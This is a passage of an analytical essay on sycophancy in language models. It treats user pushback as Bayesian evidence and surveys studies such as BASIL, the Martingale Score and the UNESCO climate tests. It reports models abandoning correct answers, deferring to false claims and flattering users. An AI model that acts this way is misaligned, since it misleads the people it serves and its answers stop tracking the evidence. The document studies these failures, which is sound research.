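Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from treating all feedback as the same kind of evidence. It matters whether an objection concerns a public fact or the user's own situation. Anyone with the right sources can check a public fact, such as the year a station opened. The user's own situation includes what they meant, what is on their screen and whether they eat meat, which the user can usually observe and the assistant can't.

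The assistant has read more than the user about most public facts, so few users know better, and some hold a false belief with great confidence. Nearly all users know their own situation, and few would object to a correct statement about it. Nobody appears to have measured pushback rates separately for these two kinds of question, so the next example uses invented rates, though the ones for public facts are close to Huang's.

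Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 public questions and 1,000 questions about users' own situations, and gets 80% of each right. On the public questions, users object to 20% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. On questions about their own situations, they object to 2% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

| Type of question | Objections to right answers | Objections to wrong answers | Confidence after an objection |
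|---|---|---|---|
| Public fact | 160 | 48 | 77% |
| User's own situation | 16 | 120 | 12% |
| Both combined | 176 | 168 | 51% |

An assistant that used the combined figure would be wrong about both kinds of question. It would have about 50% confidence both in a public fact that deserved 77% and in a statement about the user's computer that was almost certainly false.

The vegan pasta recipe shows why a developer and an assistant should treat the same feedback differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues were right to exclude the user's objection from feedback meant to improve a model for everyone. Within the conversation, though, the user knows best what they want to eat, and the assistant should rewrite the recipe at once. The half of the feedback that the filter rejected therefore probably includes many of the objections an assistant should accept most readily. Liu and colleagues applied no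 such filter, which may be another reason their signal was noisy.

Many objections combine the two kinds of claim. A user might write, "I followed your steps and the printer still won't connect, so the driver must be faulty." The user saw that the printer didn't connect, but other people's experience and the manufacturer's documents may be better evidence of the cause. The assistant should take the failure seriously without assuming the driver is at fault.

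Users also make mistakes about what they have done. If 5% of people who receive correct instructions report a failure, perhaps because they mistyped something, and 80% of those who receive wrong instructions do, a report of failure is 16 times as likely when the instructions are wrong. Such a report lowers the assistant's confidence in its instructions from 80% to 20%, so they could still be correct. Asking the user to paste the exact command would help show whether the user made a mistake.

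A specific correction can also make a public fact easier to judge. If a user points out that a command will delete every account because a condition is missing, the assistant can reread the command and see that the user is right. The share of users who are informed then no longer matters. That share matters most, and Huang's low ratios are most relevant, when a user disputes a public fact without giving a reason and the assistant cannot check it.

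### Why the estimate goes out of date

The informed share also varies among public subjects. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested paid participants on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and with a chatbot. In high-school and college mathematics, people did badly alone and GPT-4o did well, so a participant's bare objection to GPT-4o's algebra should count for little. The same participant might be a nurse or a railway enthusiast, and their objections in that field would deserve more weight.

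How much users can add also depends on the model. Chang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8b as well, which is weaker than GPT-4o. People working with Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of the questions, while people working with GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone on only 15%. Users were also more likely to spot Llama's mistakes and choose the right answer despite them. Part of the reason is that a weaker model makes more mistakes that an ordinary person can see.

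As a model improves, the errors that many users would notice tend to disappear first. Suppose an older model has the accuracy and the users of the station example, so an objection has a ratio of 4 and lowers its confidence from 80% to 50%. Suppose a newer model is right 96% of the time, but only 5% of users can recognise the errors that remain, while another 5% object whatever the answer. In 1,000 conversations, users object to 48 of its 960 right answers and 4 of its 40 wrong ones. The ratio has fallen to 2, and the newer model should still be 92% confident after an objection.

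A developer who updated the model's accuracy but kept the old ratio of 4 would put that figure at 86%. Keeping the older model's rule that half of all objections are right would make the newer model's confidence in its answers far too low.

This decline may not happen where users report on their own situation. A model can't learn from more training which version of a program someone installed this morning, or what happened after the training ended. As models get better at public facts, the gap between the two kinds of question is likely to widen. Users may also learn that objecting often gets them the answer they want. If so, more of them will object to right answers, and the ratio will fall even if the model stays the same.

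Nearly half of Huang's conversations date from 2023, when assistants were far weaker than those in use now. To keep the estimate current, a developer could sample answers in each subject, have people check them against independent sources, and count how often users objected to the right and the wrong ones. Telling a 20% pushback rate from a 24% rate takes about 1,700 right answers and 1,700 wrong ones, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gap between 2% and 60% would be clear from a few dozen of each. The developer would have to repeat the count for each new model.

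## Rational deference, sycophancy and stubbornness told apart

When an objection lowers an assistant's confidence in the 1874 date from 80% to 50%, the odds that the date is right fall from 4:1 to 1:1. The assistant has therefore treated the objection as four times as likely to be made if the date is wrong as if it is right, a likelihood ratio of 4. The assistant moved too far if the evidence supports a lower ratio, too little if it supports a higher one, and about the right distance if it supports a ratio near 4.

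Rational deference means moving towards the user's view by as much as the evidence in the pushback warrants. The fall from 80% to 50% in the thousand station conversations is rational deference, because the evidence there supports a ratio of 4. On a public fact where the ratio is only 1.2, as in Huang's data, the same fall is sycophancy, because the assistant has moved further than the evidence warrants. If a user reports that some printer instructions failed, and the ratio is 16, the assistant's confidence in them should drop to 20%. Stopping at 50% is stubbornness, because the assistant has moved less than the evidence warrants. Where a popular myth lowers the ratio to one half, confidence should rise to 89%, so an assistant that stays at 80% has conceded too much.

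These labels depend on what the assistant could have known at the time, and often nobody knows the ratio precisely. For an answer that began at 80%, Huang's two sets of labels were compatible with 51% to 81% after an objection. On that evidence, it is unclear whether a fall to 65% is sycophantic or stubborn, but a fall to 10% is clearly too large.

The definitions cover only factual claims. Shapira and colleagues distinguish this factual sycophancy from excessive praise for a user's work and from excessive approval of a user's moral views or personal judgments. They warn that fixing one may not help with the others.

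### Why a changed answer proves little

Whether the assistant updated properly is separate from whether it ends up with the right date. In these four cases, the assistant starts out 80% sure the date is 1874, and few users know the date.

| What the user offers | What the assistant does | True date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan of the railway company's annual report, which has a misprint | Switches to 1876 | 1874 | Rational deference, wrong answer |
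| An unsupported "It was 1876" | Switches to 1876 | 1876 | Sycophancy, right answer |
| An unsupported "It was 1876" | Keeps 1874, slightly less sure | 1876 | Rational deference, wrong answer |
| The same misprinted scan | Keeps 1874 without reading the scan | 1874 | Stubbornness, right answer |

Someone who graded only the final dates would praise the second and fourth responses and fault the other two.

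Researchers often report a cave rate, the share of right answers that a model abandons after pushback, and sometimes a correction rate, the share of wrong answers that it replaces with right ones. An assistant that updates perfectly can still have a high cave rate. Suppose an assistant gives 800 right dates and 200 wrong ones. Users propose a different date for 4% of the right answers and the true date for 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 32 objections to right answers and 80 to wrong ones, so an answer that draws an objection has only a 29% chance of being right. The assistant should therefore switch every time, which gives it a cave rate of 100% but corrects 80 answers while losing 32.

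Ma and colleagues address this problem by controlling what the model receives. In one condition, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In another, the model gets a genuine reference note, presented either as a plain note or as the user's opinion. A change of answer is therefore unwarranted in the first condition and warranted in the second, a distinction that logs of real conversations don't guarantee.

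### What philosophers of disagreement advise

Philosophers have written a lot about how to respond when a peer, someone about as likely as you to be right, disagrees with you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes the best-known case, David Christensen's. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One works out that everyone owes $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen concludes that each should become roughly as confident in the friend's figure as in their own.

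Now take the user who says "No, that's wrong, I'm certain" about the station, with no reason given. The rival views lead to very different levels of confidence in 1874:

| View | Confidence in 1874 after the objection |
|---|---|
| Stand firm | 80% |
| Ask how often the assistant is right in disagreements like this one | 50% |
| Average the two stated confidences | 40% |
| Defer completely to the user | 0% |
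| Weigh the disagreement together with the original sources | Depends on what the sources support |

Averaging is the crudest version of the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts for as much as your own. It suits two friends with equally good track records, but with strangers it rewards exaggerated confidence. If the assistant gives 1874 an 80% chance, a user who honestly gives it 40% would bring the assistant down to 60%, but could bring it down to 40% by claiming to be certain that 1874 is wrong.

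Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a better version. When someone disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if a disagreement arose in these circumstances. The circumstances can include how tired each person is or how sure each one sounds. In the station example, the assistant is right in 40 of the 80 conversations where a user objects, so Elga's rule gives 50%. The market rule gives the same result because it also conditions on the objection.

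The user who objects therefore counts as the assistant's peer in Elga's sense, even though only 15% of users know the date. Once the two are known to disagree, they are equally likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from being equally likely to judge a question correctly, and a randomly chosen user is far less likely than the assistant to do that.

In Elga's main argument, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If you could be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, you would become convinced that you were the better judge merely because you had disagreed often. Elga calls this absurd, but a developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the assistant reviews its 80 disputed answers and assumes that 80% of them were right, which is its usual rate. It would count 64 objections to right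 answers and 16 to wrong ones, or 8% of all its right answers and 8% of all its wrong ones. It would conclude that the likelihood ratio is 1 and that users' objections are uninformative, when the true ratio is 4.

The rule also covers answers that seem absurd. If one friend says that a modest dinner costs $28 each and the other says $280, the first can reasonably stay confident, because people who come up with absurd totals have usually made a mistake. The same applies when a user says that the railway station opened in 1274. But Elga adds that if both friends find each other's answers absurd, and each has been wrong about half the time in such disagreements, each should again be 50% confident. Gemini 3 treated the claim that the year was 2025 as absurd, and Karpathy presumably found 2024 just as absurd. When a model and a person with a calendar disagree about today's date, the person is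 nearly always right, so Gemini 3 should have given very little weight to how absurd 2025 seemed.

### Whether the assistant may rely on its own evidence

Steadfast views allow you to keep your opinion when a peer disagrees. One defence is that you may have an insight or experience that you can't pass on. The usual reply is that the other person may have one too. An assistant can't show a user the training data behind the 1874 date, and a user can't easily show the assistant a childhood memory of the plaque. An assistant that stays at 80% confidence is treating the likelihood ratio as 1, which is right if the pushback is groundless but not if some of the people objecting know better.

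Kelly poses a stronger challenge in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, where he rejects equal weight in favour of the Total Evidence View. In one of his examples, two people share evidence that supports only 30% confidence in a claim, but both misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. If they split the difference, they settle on 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that this is now the reasonable opinion, because the original evidence still counts.

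An assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose it has retrieved a page that gives 1871 as the year the station opened and 1874 as the year it gained a new building, and it carelessly answers 1874 with 80% confidence. When the user doesn't object, the market rule raises its confidence in 1874 to 83%, even though its own source gives 1871 as the opening date.

Christensen replies that a response can be reasonable even when the belief it produces is not. The Stanford entry illustrates this with Jack, who has three cats and two dogs, hears a bump in the night and foolishly decides that there is an intruder. He searches upstairs, finds nobody and infers that the intruder is downstairs. His inference is sound, but his belief is still foolish. "Sycophancy" and "stubbornness", as defined here, are likewise faults in how an assistant updates, not in the belief it ends up with. An assistant can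 defer rationally and still be badly wrong because its starting confidence was wrong, so a developer has to check that confidence separately. I think the most useful practical lesson in this literature comes from Kelly's view, which favors going back to the original evidence. An assistant can often do this, unlike a dealer, who has only the orders to go on.

A second dispute concerns independence, the requirement that your reasons for discounting someone come from outside the disagreement. Under this requirement, the assistant may discount a user because people often confuse this station with the next one, but it may not conclude that the user is unreliable because 1874 is right and the user denies it. Jennifer Lackey objects that the requirement can't hold in general. If a colleague of six years says that 2 + 2 is not 4, you should conclude that something is wrong with the colleague.

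Bayes' rule is consistent with both sides, because an objection can raise or lower the chance that the user is informed. In the station example, it raises that chance from 15% to 38%, since 30 of the 80 objections come from informed users. But suppose the assistant is 99% sure of its answers and is right 99% of the time. In 10,000 conversations, informed users then make 15 objections and other users make 500, so an objection lowers the chance from 15% to 3%. Lackey is therefore right that a very secure answer is a reason to doubt whoever disputes it.

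The assistant can err by counting its confidence in its answer twice, once as the starting point and again as a reason to distrust the user. An objection with a likelihood ratio of 4 should lower that confidence from 99% to 96%. If the assistant first lowered its estimate of the chance that the user is informed to 3%, then recalculated the ratio from that figure, its confidence would fall only to 98%. Judging how likely the user is to be informed separately from its own answer helps the assistant avoid this error.

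High confidence in an answer doesn't always justify keeping it after someone objects. Christensen imagines checking a friend's ticket in a million-ticket lottery and finding that it lost. The friend then checks it too and shouts "I won!" You were extremely confident, but you should still take the friend seriously, because people almost never say this by mistake. If losers misread their tickets as winners once in two million checks, the shout makes a win about twice as likely as a loss, before counting your own check. How much weight an objection deserves depends on how rarely people object when the answer is right.

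### Deferring to someone who knows more

Elga also gives an exact account of complete deference. If you trust a weather forecaster's information and judgment completely, your probability of rain should equal hers. If you know something she doesn't, say, that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, you should adopt the probability she would have if she knew it too.

Suppose the user is the curator of the station's museum and gives 1874 only a 5% chance of being right. The assistant has found an 1874 newspaper report of the opening that she has never seen, and such a report is 19 times as likely to exist if the date is right. Combining this evidence with her odds of 1 to 19 gives even odds, so an assistant that fully trusts her judgment should be at 50%. The assistant would be ignoring the report if it copied her 5%, or her judgment if it stayed at 80%.

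Elga thinks such trust is rarely appropriate, since people would stop trusting even a good forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants. The harder problem for an assistant is finding out whether the user really runs a museum. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to identify an expert: the arguments on each side, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and a track record. With an anonymous user, the assistant usually has only the arguments and any signs of bias in the conversation.

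### Who chooses to speak up

In the philosophers' examples, both people have to give a verdict, whether they are friends working out the bill or spectators saying which horse won. Users, however, can stay silent. That option is built into the market model, where orders come only from people who chose to trade.

Suppose the assistant asked every user in the station example whether 1874 is right. The 15% who know would answer correctly, and if the other 85% guessed, half of them would say no. A "no" would then be only 1.35 times as likely when the date is wrong as when it is right, so confidence should fall from 80% to 75%. If one of the same users objects unprompted, confidence should fall to 50%, because most users who don't know the date stay silent. Elga's rule can count this as one of the circumstances of the disagreement, but the horse race example gives no reason to look for it. An assistant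 that ends every answer with "Is that right?" may also get more objections, each of which is weaker evidence of an error.

The market model also falls short because it assumes that the dealer's starting probabilities are correct, so it treats an order as evidence about the asset and never about the dealer's reasoning. A user's objection can be evidence about both the answer and the assistant's reasoning. For example, if a user shows that the assistant misread a table of opening dates, the assistant should also doubt the other dates it took from the table.

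### BASIL and the model's own arithmetic

The discussion so far covers what a model should do. Finding out what models actually do requires extracting probabilities from them. *Quantifying Sycophancy as Deviations from Bayesian Rationality in LLMs* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a model's updates agree with its own stated probabilities. The revised version, *BASIL*, adds a calibration method and two ways of training models.

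The test begins with an uncertain outcome, such as whether two negotiators will reach a deal, and a piece of evidence, such as that both are willing to compromise. The model estimates the probability of a deal, the probability of the evidence, and the probability of the evidence if there is a deal. Suppose its estimates are 40%, 50% and 80%. Bayes' rule then implies that the probability of a deal given the evidence should be 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 64%.

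The model then gives that last probability directly, in three versions of the question. The first supplies only the evidence, the second adds that a named person believes there will be a deal because of it, and the third presents that belief as the user's own ("I believe"). The descriptive measure is how far the answer shifts towards the user's opinion, and the normative measure is how much further it ends up from the Bayesian figure.

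The same shift toward a user's belief can make one model less accurate and another more accurate. Suppose the rational estimate is 64%. One model gives 70% from the evidence alone and 76% after the user states a belief, while another goes from 52% to 58%. Both shift by 6 points, but only the second moves closer to 64%. Atwell and colleagues describe this second pattern as a distortion that happens to compensate for a stubborn model's other error.

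The researchers used three tasks: predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether behaviour was socially acceptable when the country was not given at first. The revised version covers two small Llama 3.2 models, Mistral 7B, Phi-4, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Every model shifted towards the user's stated belief when the researchers sampled five answers to each question. The shift was equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.2 for the least affected model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and by about 1.7 for the most affected, GPT-4o mini. A named third party's belief had much less effect.

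When the user gave an opinion, the typical error fell by about 10 points for GPT-4o mini but rose by about 3 for the larger Llama. Atwell and colleagues stress that error rose where a model had already overshot the Bayesian figure, and mostly fell where it had undershot. The rise is simple arithmetic, since an estimate that is already too high gets worse when it moves higher. The useful finding is that a sycophantic shift doesn't reliably make a model's probabilities less coherent, so a test of coherence alone could miss it.

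In the first version, models also often moved in the wrong direction, lowering a probability when the evidence was supposed to raise it. Poor evidence explains some of these errors. A language model wrote the evidence for two of the three tasks. When two people reviewed the revised version's evidence about conversations, one judged only 80% of it to be good and the other only 74%.

Calibration reduced the Bayesian error when the researchers corrected both the starting and the updated probabilities, but increased it when they corrected only the starting ones. Suppose a model assigns 60% to outcomes that happen 40% of the time, then moves to 80% after seeing evidence. Its odds have gone from 1.5 to 4, an update by a factor of 2.7. If a researcher corrects the 60% to 40% and leaves the 80% alone, the model appears to have updated by a factor of 6. Correcting both figures keeps the factor at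 2.7 and turns the 80% into 64%.

Neither training method needs correct answers. BayesSFT fine-tunes a model to state the probability that Bayes' rule implies, with the same target whether or not the user gives an opinion. BayesDPO uses pairs of candidate probabilities to train the model to prefer the more Bayesian one. Both significantly reduced Bayesian error in small Llama models. BayesDPO also reduced the shift towards users overall. BayesSFT's effect on this shift was less stable. The shift in log odds fell from 1.16 to 0.03 when the researchers asked each question once, but rose from 0.48 to 0.77 when they sampled five answers.

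A more basic problem is that the target gives the user's opinion no weight, as if its likelihood ratio were always 1. That is defensible in these tasks, because a user who has read the same half of a negotiation as the model knows no more about how it ends. But if training against sycophancy taught a model to ignore the user's view everywhere, the model would be stubborn in a conversation about the user's printer, staying at 80% when it should drop to 20%.

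### Whether a stated probability is a belief

Atwell and colleagues treat the numbers as commitments that a model makes in its behaviour, without claiming that they reveal an inner state. Even so, the numbers should stay roughly the same when only the form of the question changes, and they don't. In the first version, Llama 3.1 gave outcomes an average probability of 80% when asked for a percentage, but 55% when asked how many times out of ten it would say that the outcome was true. For Llama 3.2, the average rose from 55% to 71% with the same change.

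The probabilities a model gives can also be inconsistent with one another. A model might put the probability of an outcome at 80%, of the evidence at 60%, and of the evidence given the outcome at 90%. Bayes' rule then gives the outcome a probability of 120% given the evidence. Atwell and colleagues capped such figures at 100%, and about 17% of their benchmark probabilities were exactly 0 or 1 before calibration, compared with 5% after. A benchmark of 100% that comes from inconsistent inputs is a poor standard for what a rational agent would believe.

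Finally, a probability that a model states just after a user says "I believe" is part of its reply to that user, so the model could shade the number out of politeness and still answer as before when the user won't see it. The experiment by Shapira and colleagues that varied who would see the answer suggests that politeness doesn't fully explain the shift, but a test that collects only stated numbers can't settle the question. I would trust a measured shift more if it also appeared in what the model did, such as which date it put on the plaque.

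### Predictable changes of mind

Another test, which does not require likelihoods, is whether a belief's current level predicts the direction of its next change. A rational belief's level should not, because such a belief, like a dealer's price, is a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement. For many questions, they record a model's belief before and after some reasoning and fit a straight line:

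change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which should be zero. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts 40 points higher than another will on average shift upward by 4 points more. A positive score therefore means that a model's reasoning tends to strengthen whatever view it already leaned towards, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The tests covered six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model, usually GPT-4o, measured the beliefs by reading each step of the reasoning and rating how strongly it favoured a conclusion. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive scores. The average scores per step were 0.04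 for forecasting, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely helped, lowering the average score from 0.075 to 0.072.

When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, none of the scores differed significantly from zero. But debate did not eliminate entrenchment elsewhere, and many of the scores for papers were higher with debate. On forecasting questions, predictions were less accurate in the setups with larger scores, but He and colleagues could not show the same link for papers.

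Some of the apparent entrenchment may come from how the second model read the text. If a model hedges at the start of its reasoning and writes plainly at the end, a reader might rate the same opinion at 60% and then at 80%. The ratings agreed well with those of two human readers, but the humans might have made the same mistake. Random errors in the first rating push the score down instead, since a belief rated too high by chance tends to be rated lower next time.

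A nonzero score can also reflect bad starting beliefs. If a model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, good evidence will predictably lower that confidence because it started too high.

Nobody in these experiments pushed back, but He and colleagues suggest extending the test to sycophancy. That would require including the conversations where users agree or say nothing. In the station example, an assistant that reacts to objections but ignores silence loses 2.4 points per conversation on average, which is predictable and therefore irrational. The slope alone could miss this, because a model that lost 5 points on every question would have a Martingale Score of exactly zero. The researcher should also check the average change.

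### Consistent and still wrong

A model can pass all of these tests and still have wrong assumptions about the people it talks to. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a version of this with the roles reversed, where a rational person consults an agreeable chatbot. The person names a hypothesis, the chatbot supplies examples that fit it, and the person mistakes them for a fair sample of the world.

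If 1,000 such people each give hypothesis A an 80% chance and hypothesis B a 20% chance, and choose which to name in those proportions, 800 name A and 200 name B. The chatbot then gives each group examples that fit the hypothesis it named, until the 800 are almost certain of A and the 200 almost certain of B. The average belief in A is still 80%, so nobody could have predicted the direction of the changes, and every person applied Bayes' rule correctly to what they thought they were seeing. But if B is true, 800 people are now almost certain of something false, whereas fair examples would have led all 1,000 to B.

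Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of those who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who talked to an unmodified GPT-5.1. The unmodified chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

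An assistant can misjudge its users in the same way. Suppose it assumes it has the informed users of the station example, when nobody is informed and 8% of users object at random. Both populations object equally often, so counting objections won't reveal the mistake. The assistant also passes a test of coherence, because its drop in confidence from 80% to 50% after an objection follows correctly from its assumptions. It passes the martingale test too, because its confidence rises to 83% in the other 92% of conversations, which keeps the average at 80%.

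After 1,000 conversations, the assistant is 50% confident in each of 80 disputed answers, and 64 of them are right. Someone has to look up the dates to find that out.

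## What language models do when users push back

### Early results

Most of the early experiments date from 2023 and tested models now far out of date. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy across the commercial assistants of the time. They also found that both people and the models trained to predict people's ratings often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. In the FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues showed that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) notes that cave rates in this early work ranged from 10% to 80%, depending on the model and the wording of the challenge.

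In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT much more flattering. But flattery is different from abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back, and Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the two share a mechanism inside a model.

Later that year, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They measured each model's confidence when it had no memory of its first answer, which is impossible to do with people. The models were overconfident in their first answers, and this made them reluctant to change. Yet the same models gave far more weight to advice against their answers than to advice in their favour, in a way that doesn't fit Bayes' rule.

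Unequal weights can be correct, since an objection in the station example should move the assistant's confidence much further than silence does. The mistake is giving objections more weight than the evidence supports.

### The newest chatbots

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate science at the COP31 conference. The researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026). But when the researchers disputed correct answers from 15 of the models, all 15 abandoned some of those answers (IBTimes UK, *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, 2026).

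The researchers pushed back with plain disagreement, false claims of expertise and made-up evidence. There are popular myths about climate science, so plain disagreement probably has a likelihood ratio near or below 1, and a model that gives way to it is almost certainly sycophantic. Made-up evidence is harder to assess. A model that can't look up a citation may have some reason to become less confident, though rarely enough to abandon a well-established finding.

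An informal test described in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) gave a different result. Illingworth held 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false climate claims and the same kinds of pressure. None of the chatbots changed its answer at the first objection, whereas most of the changes in the UNESCO experiment came at that point. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying the claim was false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist.

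This is weak evidence that newer chatbots have improved. A chatbot that changed its answer 28% of the time would still keep its answers in all nine conversations about one time in twenty. The UNESCO report doesn't break down this experiment's results by model and names only two of the 15 models, so we can't tell whether the two tests got different results for the same ones.

### Objections with and without an answer

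Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They showed each model a question and its own earlier answer, added one line from the user, and asked for the answer again. In a control version, they deleted only the user's line. The control matters because some models change their answers when asked a second time. On the longer problems in an arithmetic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers when the user had not objected.

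In the main test, models judged whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable in each of 240 short moral stories. In some versions the user stated the opposite opinion, and in others the user only disputed the answer. The table shows how much each kind of statement raised the rate at which four of the models changed their verdict, in percentage points.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
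|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model's response to one kind of message barely predicted its response to the other. Across ten models, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. The models ranked in much the same order for insults as for polite disputes, but insults had a smaller effect on them.

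When a question has only two possible answers, denying one amounts to asserting the other, so a dispute and a stated opinion point in the same direction. They could still deserve different weights, for example if users who state an opinion know more than users who only object. But GPT-5 mini moved eight times as far for an opinion as for a dispute, while Haiku 4.5 moved further for the dispute, and these weightings can't both be right for the same users. Some of the difference may come from tone, since the opinion in the table was more confident than the dispute.

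Pushback also swayed the models much more on stories where their own answers already varied. On ten stories, at least 4 of the 21 verdicts Sonnet 5 gave without any objection went against its usual one. The user's opinion raised its rate of changing its verdict on these stories by 92 percentage points. Bayes' rule predicts something like this, because a weak objection can tip a belief that is already near 50%.

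A model's change of answer is harder to defend on questions it answers consistently. On stories where Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21, the user's opinion still raised the rate at which it changed its verdict by 17.5 percentage points. That record is compatible with up to a 13% chance that the model would give the other verdict. If we treat how often the model gives a verdict as its confidence in that verdict, Sonnet 5 was at least 87% confident, and only an objection with a ratio above 6.7 should have changed its answer. The user's opinion did not raise Claude Opus 5's rate of changing, even on stories where its own verdicts varied.

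Studies of factual questions more often find that naming an answer has a larger effect than only challenging the assistant's answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while asserting something false changed 15–34%. A named answer can deserve more weight on factual questions. In the station example, a user who named 1871 gave the assistant much more information than one who only denied 1874.

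The two kinds of objection also seem to work through different parts of a model. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in three small open models. When a user named an answer, certain early heads carried that opinion forward before the model had retrieved its own answer. "Are you sure?" worked through a separate set of heads, which suppressed the original answer. A fix for one kind of pushback may therefore have no effect on the other.

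### Whether models are seeking approval

According to a common explanation, models defer to users because developers trained them on human ratings, and people rate agreement highly. Shapira and colleagues tested this by varying the source of a false claim. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a wrong option, and attributed that sentence to the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

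Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user, which we would not expect if they were only trying to please the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, the models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models followed the user more often than an uncredentialed third party, which suggests the user has some extra influence.

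The researchers also told the models how often a source had been right in the past, giving a figure of 20%, 50% or 90%. The models followed the source more often as this figure rose. For comparison, suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer an 80% chance and spreads the rest evenly. If a mistaken source is equally likely to name any wrong option, Bayes' rule gives these results after the source names a different answer:

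| How often the source is right | Confidence in the original answer | Confidence in the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 5% |
| 50% | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 29% | 65% |

The model should therefore switch only for the source that is right 90% of the time. But in the experiment, Shapira and colleagues chose wrong options that another model found plausible. A mistaken source would be more likely to name a plausible wrong option, so its statement is weaker evidence than the table implies.

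Credentials mattered less in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text. A plain statement of the wrong answer succeeded 58% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 45% for appeals to authority and 40% for appeals to what other people thought. Models that rank sources sensibly in one setting may therefore ignore their credentials in another.

Shapira and colleagues' other evidence is the audience experiment described earlier, in which hiding the answer from the user made little difference. The models might have ignored the instruction about their audience, so the researchers asked them directly who would see their replies and added a game in which one choice earned points only if the user received the reply. These checks confirmed that the models understood the instruction and could act on it.

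The audience experiment is evidence against the idea that models give way mainly to win approval in the current conversation. It is weaker evidence about where the habit came from, because a model trained on people's ratings might have learned to trust whatever users assert, and would then do so even when no user was watching. To settle that question, researchers would need to compare models before and after each stage of training.

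### Where in training the behaviour arises

To train an assistant, developers usually start with a base model that has learned to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations. Next, in preference training, they reward the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of small open models from different stages of training. When a claim appeared alongside the original question, even base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training made some of these differences larger but mostly didn't reverse them. This kind of deference therefore began before training on human ratings.

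When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, but every later version abandoned right answers more often than its base model did. This problem was already present after fine-tuning on example conversations. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in the OLMo 2 models.

Naming an alternative answer had an even stronger effect. The fully or partly trained assistants followed "I think the answer is X" in 12–52% of cases when it came with the question, but in 61–100% when it came in reply to their own answer. Several changed their most firmly held answers about as often as their least firm ones. Qwen2.5 Instruct instead changed nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, which is closer to what Bayes' rule requires.

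Yao and colleagues also measured separately how firmly a model held its answer and how far a claim moved it. They measured the movement in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so it corresponds to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In the released OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, a user's or professor's opinion in the original prompt moved the answer two to four units more than a mere mention of the same option did, which multiplies the odds by roughly 7 to 55.

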